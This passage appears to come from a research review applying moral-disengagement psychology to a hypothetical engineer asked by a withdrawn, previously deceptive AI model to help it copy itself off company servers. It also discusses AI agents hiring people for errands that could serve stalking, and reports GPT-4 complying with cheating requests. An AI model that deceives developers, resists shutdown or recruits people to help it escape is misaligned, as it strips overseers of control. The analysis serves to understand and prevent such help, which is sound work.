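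In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) used a measure that is harder to fake, people's estimates of the time between an act and its result. That time seems shorter to people when they act deliberately than when somebody else moves their hand. The researchers put female students in pairs, and one student pressed keys that could take money from the other or, in a second group, give her a painful shock. The student pressing the keys earned five pence each time she harmed her partner. A tone sounded a fraction of a second after each key press, and she estimated the delay. The two later swapped roles.

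The estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when the students chose freely and 437 when an experimenter stood over them and gave orders. Their estimates under orders were close to those they gave when the experimenter pushed their finger down on the key. In a follow-up, 20 students rated their responsibility at 87% when they chose freely and 35% under orders. Their brains also responded less strongly to the tone under orders.

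So "I was only following orders" may describe something people really feel. But the estimates also lengthened when the order was to leave the other student alone, which needs no excuse. The effect therefore probably comes from following orders in general, and it might then make the excuse easier to believe. The students also didn't do more harm under orders. They gave about 31 shocks in 60 trials when they were free to choose, and the experimenters ordered 30. Caspar and colleagues add that their finding does not legitimise the defence Nazi officials offered at Nuremberg, because society can still expect people to resist.

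In the first experiment the free trials always came before the ordered ones, so boredom or habit might explain some of the difference. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) varied the sequence of the trials and had a third student give the commands. The result was much the same. Students rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely and 41% when another student told them what to do, even though they all took turns in each role. An order can apparently weaken the feeling of responsibility even without an institution behind it.

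The students who gave the commands rated their own responsibility at about 82%, but their time estimates were no shorter when they gave the order than when they watched somebody else choose. They may have reported what they thought they ought to feel, and perhaps neither they nor the student pressing the key fully experienced the act as their own. A simpler explanation is that the time measure may depend on moving one's own hand, and the commanders only spoke.

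### Did Milgram's volunteers obey or join in?

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who is first author of *Meta-Milgram*) reject the idea of an agentic state. They think Milgram's volunteers were "engaged followers", who continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in his scientific work. According to the extracts in the Association for Psychological Science's *Not Obedience But Followership*, the volunteers had to choose between an experimenter who wanted help advancing science and a learner who appealed to ordinary decency.

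Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith asked social psychologists and students to rate how strongly the teachers in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where the raters expected teachers to identify more with the experimenter. This is suggestive, but the psychologists may already have known Milgram's results, and nobody had measured what the teachers themselves felt.

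Other evidence comes from the archives. In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues found that the most striking thing about participants' later reactions was how happy they were to have taken part. People who felt that an authority had forced them to torture a stranger would be unlikely to say this. But by then participants also knew that they hadn't hurt anyone, which may explain some of their happiness.

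As a last resort, the experimenter told participants they had no choice, which was his clearest order. In a partial replication that the psychologist Jerry Burger published in 2009, nobody who heard this order continued. This is some evidence against Milgram's account, although only the most reluctant participants heard it.

Some researchers doubt both accounts. In *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*, Jarrett (2017) describes research that challenges the idea that participants knowingly did harm. In *A truth that does not always speak its name*, Haslam and Reicher (2018) argue that interviews with participants, analysed by the sociologists Hollander and Turowetz, confirm and extend the followership account. The two views may be compatible, since people who side with a scientist are also likely to trust him not to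 let anyone come to harm.

If Milgram was right, convincing the engineer that she will be responsible for whatever she does could restrain her. If Reicher and Haslam are right, this could fail or even encourage her, because an engaged follower wants credit for helping. She would be using moral justification, and the authority would matter to her mainly as the representative of a cause. Reicher and Haslam's account seems to fit an AI sympathizer better, since she is drawn to the model even though it has no power to give her orders.

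### Getting a machine to do it

People can also displace responsibility downwards. Bandura noticed that superiors often only hint at what they want subordinates to do, so that they can later claim ignorance. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants to test whether people do something similar with machines.

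In the first two studies, participants watched ten rolls of a die in private and earned one cent for each point reported. Someone who rolled a two could earn four extra cents by reporting a six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
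| A machine following rules | Wrote down what to report for each number | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12 to 16% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. People want the money, but they also want to think of themselves as honest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has spelled out a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a preference and can tell themselves that the machine worked out the rest. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, Köbis says that people are more willing to cheat through machines "especially when they don't have to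 say it outright".

The last figure may exaggerate how few people were honest. Only one of the dial's seven settings was "maximize accuracy", so people turning it at random would have chosen that setting about 14% of the time, which is almost exactly the result. But people were clearly leaning towards profit, because at least a third of those who cheated chose "maximize profit", compared with the one in six or so expected from random turning.

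Deniability also doesn't explain all the results. Honesty unexpectedly fell by 20 points even when people wrote explicit rules, perhaps because it is easier to write a dishonest rule once than to tell a lie several times. When participants in the second study could choose whether to use a machine, about half did, regardless of how vague the instructions were. They don't seem to have sought out vagueness, though they took advantage of it when it was available. The researchers also asked many questions about participants' moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers, so the idea that vague instructions spare people's consciences is inferred from participants' behavior.

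Whether the agent is a machine seems to matter less than how vague the instructions are. In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human and for an AI model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no reliable difference between those for the human and those for the AI. A similar study about tax found only a small difference. On average, people wanted an AI agent to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%.

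The difference was bigger in how the agents responded. When people asked for outright cheating on the die rolls, 42% of human agents complied, although refusing cost them a bonus, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax study, the figures were 26% and 61%. Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, so the machine figures are weak evidence about current ones. The human figures still matter because they show that a person may refuse, a safeguard people lose when they stop asking other people. The engineer would also have to make the request to a colleague's face.

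An engineer who would never type "copy the withdrawn model to a private server" might therefore be willing to type "keep the service available whatever happens". If the coding agent then copied the model, she could be both surprised and relieved. In this experiment, though, the prize was a few cents and the cheating had no obvious victim. Most people would probably be more careful when lives might be at risk. It is also unclear how habits of delegation develop over time, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists delegation's effect on honesty as an open question.

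### Do other people accept the excuse?

An excuse is more useful if others accept it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. Then 633 Americans, who knew what kind of advice each person had received, could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish that person. Each point spent took three from the person punished.

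| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from an AI | 4.33 |
| Unselfish advice from a person | 6.21 |
| Unselfish advice from an AI | 6.03 |

Observers punished people who had followed selfish advice about a fifth less than people who had received no advice, whether or not the advice came from an AI, so they accepted the excuse to a limited extent. The engineer could also expect harsher treatment if she went ahead after another AI system had advised her to refuse.

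The observers also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all with the person who chose) to 100 (all with the adviser). After selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for human advisers and 35.7 for AI advisers, so observers held the person who chose more responsible in both cases, and slightly more so when the adviser was an AI. Leib and colleagues treat this as exploratory, and a two-point gap is too small to support a strong conclusion.

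The experiment concerned a legal and fairly ordinary kind of selfishness, and the observers never read the advice. They might judge the engineer much more harshly. She knew that the model had deceived people before, so following its advice was reckless at best, not merely unlucky as it would have been with a trusted source.

### When the AI does the asking

In the engineer's case, the model makes the request, so experiments in which people take orders from machines are more relevant than the die-roll studies, in which people give machines instructions. *Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) repeated a shortened version of Milgram's experiment with 40 people. Half had a humanoid robot as the experimenter and half had a human, and 90% of each group obeyed to the end. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier and colleagues, 2013) found less obedience to a robot than to a man.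 When told to keep renaming computer files for 80 minutes, nearly half of the participants persisted for a small robot, compared with a large majority for the man.

People may even follow a machine they have seen fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) filled a building with artificial smoke, and all 26 participants followed a robot that was supposed to guide them out. Half of them had watched the same robot lose its way a few minutes earlier.

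These samples are small, and all the robots gave instructions on the researchers' behalf. Participants could reasonably assume that a university had approved those instructions, so they may have been deferring to the researchers rather than to the robot. The engineer can't assume this, because her company has withdrawn the model. Her situation is more like the version of Milgram's experiment in which one experimenter said to continue and the other said to stop, and only 4 of 20 teachers continued. The model's request is also for a favour rather than an order, and Milgram's volunteers rarely went to 450 volts unless someone told them to.

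So displacement seems a weak explanation for an engineer who helps a model that everyone knows has been discredited. It would fit better in a company where an AI system assigns staff many of their daily tasks. An engineer there might carry out a harmful instruction along with twenty routine ones, and feel no more responsible for it than the students did for pressing a key.

She could also displace responsibility onto the model as both authority and agent. Suppose the model asks her only to leave its access open for one more night, and then copies itself. She can tell herself that the model had the idea and did the copying, and that she only failed to close its access. But the copying would not have happened if she had closed it.

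### Whether an AI can take the blame

The model might offer to take responsibility, as Milgram's experimenter did when worried teachers asked who would answer for any harm to the learner. Someone who takes responsibility has something to lose if things go wrong, which gives others a reason to believe that person has thought about the risks. A scientist who kills a volunteer, for example, can lose his job and go to prison.

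An AI model has no job or savings to lose and can't go to prison. Its developers can delete it, retrain it or restrict its access, and if it has interests, some of these might count as punishment. But this model already faces a shutdown, so it has little to lose by promising to take the blame. If the engineer helps it escape, the only people who could hold it to that promise lose control of it.

Some philosophers think that AI systems could be moral agents, and others deny that they can be morally responsible. The engineer doesn't need to settle this, because any responsibility the AI has wouldn't reduce the engineer's own. If a bank robber confesses, the driver of the getaway car is still guilty. The scale that Leib and colleagues used made observers divide responsibility between two parties, but both can be fully responsible.

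People seem to have some sense that an AI makes a poor scapegoat, though the evidence is mixed. Leib and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from humans to advice from algorithms. They also cite an experiment in which people felt that they shared responsibility equally with either kind of adviser. An AI's offer to take the blame could ease the engineer's conscience even if the offer made no sense. Researchers could test this by having an AI, a person or nobody offer to take the blame for a harmful act, and comparing how many participants go ahead.

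Outside the laboratory, the human has so far tended to bear the consequences. Leib and colleagues mention lawyers who relied on AI tools and had to pay fines of $1,000 to $15,000.

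## Diffusing responsibility across many contributors

People can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels responsible for the harm. Bandura described three ways this happens: people divide the work into small parts, decide as a group, or act alongside so many others that no single act seems to matter. At the engineer's company, one colleague might give the model disk space while another leaves a connection open, a team might vote to postpone the shutdown, or hundreds of users might each pass on a message for the model.

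### Dividing the work

Executions are an extreme case of divided work. Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, studied prison staff in three Southern US states. Osofsky had done 246 interviews by 2003, according to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*. The staff rated their agreement with 19 statements, such as that murderers have lost the right to live.

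| Group | Role | Moral disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Execution team | Carries out the execution | Highest, especially for justifications, denial of personal responsibility and dehumanization |
| Support team | Comforts the victim's family and the prisoner | Rejected it most firmly |
| Other guards | None | Rejected it, but less firmly than the support team |

Bandura's encyclopedia article *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* describes how the execution team straps the prisoner down. One member does the left leg, another the right leg, and others the head and each side of the upper body. "We each have a small role on the team," one of them said. The guard who strapped down legs at 126 executions said, "I wasn't the executioner." They all knew that the prisoner was about to die, so if dividing the work helped them, it probably did so by giving each person a small technical job to concentrate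 on rather than by hiding the outcome.

The study can't show how much the division of work contributed, because it had no comparison team in which one person did everything. Guards who already approved of executions may have been more willing to join the team, and the statements they accepted are also ordinary arguments for the death penalty. In several remarks, the guards displaced responsibility, for example by saying that the decision belonged to judges and juries.

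The support teams also had a small part in a divided process, yet they rejected the excuses more firmly than guards who had no part at all. Bandura reports that the teams became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, but he attributes this to hearing families describe the murders, not to the division of work.

Having a small role did not fully protect people from distress. One member of an execution team was troubled that later executions no longer bothered him. The Death Penalty Information Center describes executioners who had migraines or fainting spells around the time of executions.

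### Deciding as a group

Bandura's article also describes how jurors who pass death sentences play down their part in the collective decision and say that appeal judges will have the final word. One retiring warden thought there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to decide who would start the injection. This is only his opinion, but Bandura, Underwood and Fromson found in a 1975 experiment that people gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with others.

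A team at the engineer's company could behave similarly. Suppose five people agree to give the model another week, each because the other four seem comfortable. The minutes record that "the team decided", and afterwards nobody remembers being in favour. But if the rules require all five to agree, any one of them could have blocked the extra week. Most American states that have the death penalty require a unanimous jury to impose it, so a juror there who feels that the decision belongs to the group is overlooking their own power to prevent a death sentence.

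### When nobody's choice seems decisive

A person is pivotal if changing their choice would change the outcome. A juror who can veto a death sentence is pivotal whenever all the other jurors favour it. In a large crowd, each person may be almost certain that they are not pivotal.

Suppose the model asks several people to copy it and needs only one of them to agree. The engineer's refusal makes a difference only if everyone else refuses too. If *n* other people decide independently and each refuses with probability *r*, the chance that she is pivotal is:

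*p* = *r*ⁿ

| Other people asked | Each refuses with 50% probability | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 48% | 93% |
| 50 | Practically 0% | 0.5% | 61% |

The numbers fall quickly. Even if each of 50 colleagues is 90% likely to refuse, it's almost certain that at least one will agree.

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to have mice killed. Participants saw a video of mice dying in a gas chamber, so they knew what they were agreeing to. Of the 124 who each decided whether one mouse would die, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided at the same time in groups of eight, without learning what the others chose. If at least one person in a group took the money, all eight of its mice died. In this version, 58.6% took the money, and the mice in every group died.

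(The mice were left over from laboratory breeding, and the laboratories would normally have killed them. The experiment therefore saved some, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

The difference of about 13 percentage points is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 25. But Falk and colleagues found a similar effect in a second experiment, in which participants could keep €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation of €120. They also ran a version where the eight people chose in turn and could see what had happened so far, and had participants play a second round.

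| Situation | Kept the money, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Eight people choosing at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Eight people choosing in turn | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| Only those who chose first in their group | 43.3% | 76.7% |

People who decided alone behaved the same way twice, while those in groups became more selfish once they had seen a donation destroyed.

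The figure of 72.1% overstates how willing people were to do harm. When they chose in turn, about 32% took the €10 if nobody had yet destroyed the donation. About 95% took it if someone already had, but by then the charity would get nothing whatever they chose, so taking the money did no further harm.

### Were these people making excuses?

In Falk and colleagues' explanation of the results, people who care only about outcomes take the €10 unless the amount they would pay to prevent the harm, multiplied by their chance of being pivotal, is more than €10. Someone who would pay €50 to save eight mice, for example, should take the money if they think their chance of being pivotal is below 20% (0.2 × €50 = €10). People who thought they were less likely to be pivotal did take the money more often.

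That pattern could also arise because kind people spare the mice and expect others to be kind too, which leads them to believe that they are pivotal. The charity experiment provides better evidence that beliefs affected choices, because participants whose estimate fell between rounds were more likely to keep the money in the second round.

People also didn't seem to adjust their beliefs to suit themselves. In the charity experiment, uninvolved observers made estimates similar to the participants'. If anything, participants overestimated their influence. In the mouse groups, 41.4% of people chose to spare the mice, so the chance of being pivotal was about 0.2% (0.414⁷), but half the participants put it above 10%. Telling them how little they could change might have made them behave worse.

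So it isn't obvious that they were morally disengaging. A person who thinks only outcomes matter, and believes the mice will die anyway, breaks none of their own standards by taking the money. Others have a rule against taking part in killing, whatever the outcome. Among those who were certain they couldn't save the mice, 17.9% still refused the money. Someone who has such a rule but drops it when seven other people are involved is more likely to be disengaging.

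If all eight people in a group take the money because they expect somebody else to take it, each can correctly say that refusing alone would have changed nothing. But together they have killed mice that all of them might have preferred to save.

### "Someone else would have done it"

People often use the same reasoning as an excuse outside the laboratory. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, who helped hide huge losses at the energy company Enron. If he had refused, he said, "they would have just found another CFO", though he added that this didn't excuse what he did. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by telling Parliament that other Western countries would readily supply the weapons.

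People who help an AI could also say that someone else would do it if they refused, and sometimes that would be true. But people can easily overestimate how replaceable they are. Finding a replacement takes time, and a delay could matter a great deal if the company is about to shut the model down. The next person might also refuse, or report the request. A refusal can also influence others who hear about it.

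Extra helpers may also do extra harm. In the mouse experiment, one selfish choice killed all eight mice, so a second made no difference. But if two people copy a model to different servers, the company has to find both copies, so the second helper can't excuse themselves by saying that the model had already escaped.

### AI agents that hire people

An AI might not need sympathizers for small tasks, because it could pay strangers. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for jobs in the physical world, opened on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that by July the site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups.

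Most of the jobs have been small and odd. JURIST mentions checking whether a shop exists, holding up a street sign for a photograph and watering a tree. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes a request to hand a cold Pepsi to a man named David outside a club in Barcelona. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions data collection for AI and robotics firms and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

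People's requests are much better documented than any work done in response. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the 303 listings visible on 20 February. They offered 12,049 places for workers and attracted tens of thousands of applications, but only 295 places, about 2%, had been filled, and one of the paper's tables implies even fewer. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no worker. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent proof, but never received an acceptance or any money. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing.

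Some requests were more worrying. Mehta and Deshkumar place about 35 listings in their categories of abuse, though elsewhere they count 51. One poster wanted up to 100 people to open Google accounts at $12 to $15 each. Another offered $60 an hour for someone to pose as a software engineer in job interviews and daily meetings. A series of seven listings had workers phone a public library and send the answers to a computer program.

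It is often unclear whether an AI was behind a listing. Software may have posted the 99 listings that came through channels designed for programs, but people can use those channels too. Workers can't easily tell, because the site labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 listings. The listings show that a market for such tasks exists and that many people apply, although few seem to have been hired in its first weeks. They are not evidence that a misaligned AI has recruited anyone.

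### Not knowing and not looking

JURIST describes how somebody could track a victim through a site where AI agents hire people. An agent would pay one worker to note when a person leaves a building, a second to photograph another address and a third to record which car is parked somewhere at night. Each errand looks harmless, and only the agent and whoever instructed it have all the information.

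Like an engineer fooled by the model, these workers would not be morally disengaging, because they don't know they are helping a stalker. Krook argues that the criminal liability of people in their position would probably depend on what they knew. He also proposes holding them strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so ignorance of those risks would be no defence. This would punish some people who had not morally disengaged.

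A worker who suspects something and decides not to ask is in a different position. The advertisement for the false software engineer demanded "discretion", and anyone who took the job would have known they were deceiving an employer. Someone opening dozens of Google accounts for a stranger might not know their purpose, but could easily guess that it was bad. In a 2007 experiment by the economists Dana, Weber and Kuang, people could find out for free whether the choice that paid them best would hurt another person, but many chose not to find out and took the higher payment.

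A helper who honestly didn't know the purpose of a task would be alarmed to learn it and would probably stop, while one who had chosen not to look would more likely be annoyed at whoever told them. This difference can help tell the two apart, but the test is imperfect, since a worker who badly needs the money might feel both alarmed and annoyed.

An AI could therefore use small paid tasks to get help from people who have no sympathy for it and need no excuse for helping. Moral disengagement matters more for helpers who have seen enough to be suspicious, such as a contractor whose tasks keep involving the same withdrawn model.

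### When only a few people can help

The engineer already knows that the model deceived its developers, so she can't claim that she saw only a harmless fragment. Her job also makes her hard to replace. Perhaps three people can copy the model, compared with the million who could photograph a building. If each of the other two is independently 90% likely to refuse, there is an 81% chance that her refusal would stop the copying. If each is 99% likely to refuse, the chance is 98%. In either case, "someone else would have done it" is probably false, and she is in a good position to know that.

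Diffusion is a more tempting excuse for keeping quiet. If seven colleagues have seen the same request, she may assume that one of them has told the safety team. Falk and colleagues contrast their experiment with research on bystanders, where one person stepping in is enough to help the victim. Reporting the model works the same way, so she doesn't need the other seven to do the right thing. She can report the request even if she thinks someone else already has.

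## Discounting harm that is uncertain, delayed or spread across many people

An engineer who admits that copying the model is her own decision can still avoid guilt if she doesn't think it will hurt anyone. Bandura called this the disregard or distortion of consequences. People may not find out what their act does, or they may dispute the evidence. They may also accept the evidence but give it very little weight, which is especially easy with AI because any harm the model does is uncertain, probably years away, and would fall on people the engineer will never meet.

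### Not finding out

In a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang that became the model for later research, many people chose not to learn whether they were hurting someone. *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* reports that participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they could see that taking $6 would leave another person with $1 instead of $5, 26% took it. When they had to ask to see the other person's payment, only 56% asked, though asking was free, and 63% took the $6.

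*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments where participants could choose whether to learn how their decisions affected others. About 40% avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when the researchers provided it. The rate of avoidance varies a lot between studies, and in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* it was about two-thirds.

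Vu and colleagues think people mainly want an excuse to be selfish while keeping a good opinion of themselves. Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, are less sure. A participant who hasn't looked at how the choice affects others has no reason to take the smaller payment, so even one who was merely bored would end up choosing selfishly. Pesch and colleagues therefore gave the same participants some decisions that offered them nothing to gain.

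| What participants were dividing | Chose not to look |
|---|---|
| Money between themselves and a charity | 22.5% |
| Money between two charities, one option fairer and the other larger in total | 20.4% |
| Money between two charities, with one option plainly better | 13.5% |

People who avoided information only when their own money was at stake made about 41% of the decisions not to look in the first row. Only about half of those people had chosen generously when they had full information, and most of the rest were selfish either way. Choosing generously when informed but avoiding information when money was at stake is the pattern that best fits excuse-making, and it accounts for only about a fifth of the decisions not to look. An engineer who never opens the report on what the model did may be protecting her conscience, but she may also be busy or dislike difficult decisions.

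Her managers could keep themselves from knowing in more elaborate ways. Bandura describes officials who avoid asking obvious questions and rely on subordinates to keep bad news from them. He quotes a US secretary of state who told an adviser during the Iran affair, "Just tell me what I need to know".

### Disputing the evidence

People who can't avoid evidence of harm can dispute it. White, Bandura and Bero (2009), in *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, studied internal documents and public statements about research from four industries that damaged people's health: tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (a gas that is used to make PVC plastic and can cause liver cancer) and the industries whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. They sorted the statements by mechanism of moral disengagement, one of which was minimising or disputing harm. All but one of the mechanisms appeared in every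 industry.

The study was part of a project at the University of California, San Francisco. According to UCSF's *Corporate Strategies*, one argument for banning tobacco money from research was that the industry was simply immoral, and the project compared how different industries justified themselves. The result suggests that tobacco companies' excuses were not unusual. But White and colleagues didn't study companies with harmless products for comparison, so they couldn't show that harmful industries make more excuses than others.

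Company documents are also uncertain evidence of what anyone believed. *Trust Us*, a report by the British anti-smoking group ASH, accuses cigarette makers of saying one thing to the public and another in their boardrooms and laboratories. An executive who privately accepted that smoking kills was lying when he denied it, and he would have needed a different excuse to satisfy his own conscience.

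His denials could still help other people disengage. The European Environment Agency describes how, from the 1970s, the tobacco industry influenced the collection, interpretation and publication of data on second-hand smoke, much as it had with data on smoking in the 1950s. A salesman who read the resulting research could have sincerely believed that scientists were undecided.

The engineer has a better excuse than the salesman for discounting the harm. By the 1970s doctors had seen large numbers of smokers die, but nobody has seen a misaligned AI cause a global catastrophe, so she is right if she says there is no proof the model would cause one. She has much less reason to doubt that the model deceived its developers, because her company has records of it.

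### Victims nobody can see

Bandura argues that harm is easier to inflict when the victims are out of sight or will suffer only later. Milgram's results fit this, since fewer people obeyed when the learner was in the same room. Bandura also cites a 1970 experiment by Tilker as evidence that even a strong sense of responsibility does little to restrain people who don't see the harm.

His most famous example is the photograph of a Vietnamese girl whose clothes had burned off in a napalm attack. He thinks it probably did more to turn Americans against the war than countless written reports. This seems doubtful, because the photograph dates from June 1972, and about 60% of Americans already said the war was a mistake in a 1971 Gallup poll.

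Psychologists have tested the related idea that people care more about an identifiable victim than about a statistical one. This is hard to test because people also learn something about the victim from a name and a photograph. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) avoided this problem by varying only whether the victim had already been determined. People cared more when the victim had already been determined, even though they learned nothing about that person.

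In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught participants that people treat identifiable and statistical victims differently. Participants then gave less to identifiable victims but no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell. If the same applied to the engineer, warning her about her sympathy for the model might make her care less about the model without making her care more about strangers.

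However, FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists one replication of the 2007 study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure. Whether the victim was identifiable explained essentially none of the variation in giving (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3%). When about 2,000 Americans took part in a replication of a 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov, they also showed no extra willingness to help a single identified victim.

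These failures concern charity appeals and don't directly test the 2003 finding about victims who have yet to be determined. The engineer's potential victims are also undetermined, since nobody knows who they would be. Still, it would be unwise to put much weight on the effect. There is somewhat better evidence that people harm others less readily when they can see and hear them, though Milgram's experiments had their own faults.

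### Whether the number of victims matters

In the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. This is the standard example of scope insensitivity, in which people's concern barely grows with the number of victims. But the survey told people that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population, so some may reasonably have thought all three losses were small.

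A similar problem arises with human lives. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, or an expected 1.6 billion deaths among people alive now. Other participants, who first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, gave a median of 9.5% for extinction, so the comparison made them take the larger number of deaths more seriously.

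It didn't change how much priority they wanted society to give to preventing extinction, which both groups ranked about the same relative to healthcare, education and other current problems. In another of the surveys, Americans ranked it sixth out of eight issues, just below law and order and above transport and car crashes. But when the researchers had asked an earlier sample about it on its own, 63% agreed that it should be the highest priority.

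Some of these people may have thought about the numbers and doubted that spending more would help. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although 92% of one sample thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. The engineer has less reason to doubt that she can help, because she can decline to copy the model.

### How people judge extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst. The question is whether the difference between the second and third outcomes is worse than the difference between the first and second.

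The first step causes 6.4 billion deaths and the second another 1.6 billion, so the first is four times as bad if only the deaths count. Parfit thought the second step was worse because it also removes all future generations. Schubert and colleagues put the question, in several versions, to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The table shows what share of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order agreed with Parfit.

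| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but if humanity survives it will have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

(The American difference between the first and third rows could be due to chance.)

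Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on immediate suffering and neglect what comes later. The effect of a short reminder supports this, because people who had already considered the future and decided it didn't matter should not have changed their answers. But people can also guess from a reminder which answer the researchers want, and in the last version, the researchers told people to assume a future that nobody can guarantee.

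Disagreeing with Parfit is not a sign of moral disengagement. Some philosophers think that nobody can wrong people who will never exist, and many participants seem to have been thinking about the victims rather than ignoring them. The disagreement also makes little difference to the engineer's decision, because a disaster that killed most people alive today would be bad enough even if she gave no weight to future generations.

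### A small chance and a long delay

Suppose that copying the model adds one in a million to the chance that all eight billion people die:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

The figure of 8,000 deaths is an average. In all but one of a million such cases the copying makes no difference, and in the remaining case it kills everyone. Each person's added risk is about the risk of dying on a 250-mile car journey in Britain, which hardly anyone would worry about. An engineer who thinks about one person at a time will therefore find nothing to feel guilty about, although the risks add up to 8,000 expected deaths.

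Delay can make a large harm look small in a similar way. Economists often convert future costs into present ones by reducing them at a fixed rate each year. With *N* deaths in *t* years and a discount rate *r*, the present equivalent is:

*N* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 5% a year, a thousand deaths in 30 years count as much as about 231 deaths today (1,000 / 1.05³⁰). The choice of rate matters much more over longer periods.

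| Discount rate | 1,000 deaths in 30 years | In 100 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 742 | 370 | 137 |
| 3% | 412 | 52 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 231 | 7.6 | 0.06 |

It makes sense to discount future money, because money held now can be invested and people who are richer in future will need each extra pound less. Neither reason makes a death in 2056 less bad for the person who dies. The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later was "ethically indefensible", and many philosophers agree.

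One reason for discounting does apply to lives, because something else might intervene so that the harm never happens. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, used a rate of 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. At that rate, a thousand deaths in 30 years still count as about 970. The engineer might choose a higher rate for AI because she expects researchers to find ways to control a rogue model. But she should then leave that possibility out of her estimate of the risk, or she will count it twice.

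People don't usually do these calculations. Schubert and colleagues cite research that attributes inaction on climate change to temporal discounting, psychological distance and motivated reasoning about how serious it is. Royzman and Baron found in 2002 that people consider indirect harm more moral than direct harm. Both findings suggest that people would judge the engineer leniently, and that she might judge herself leniently too. But we can't infer from either finding how people who knowingly increase a distant risk feel about it.

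### When giving a risk little weight is reasonable

The figure of one in a million is invented, and nobody has a sound basis for choosing a real one, a situation known as deep uncertainty. There are serious arguments against letting such numbers determine what to do.

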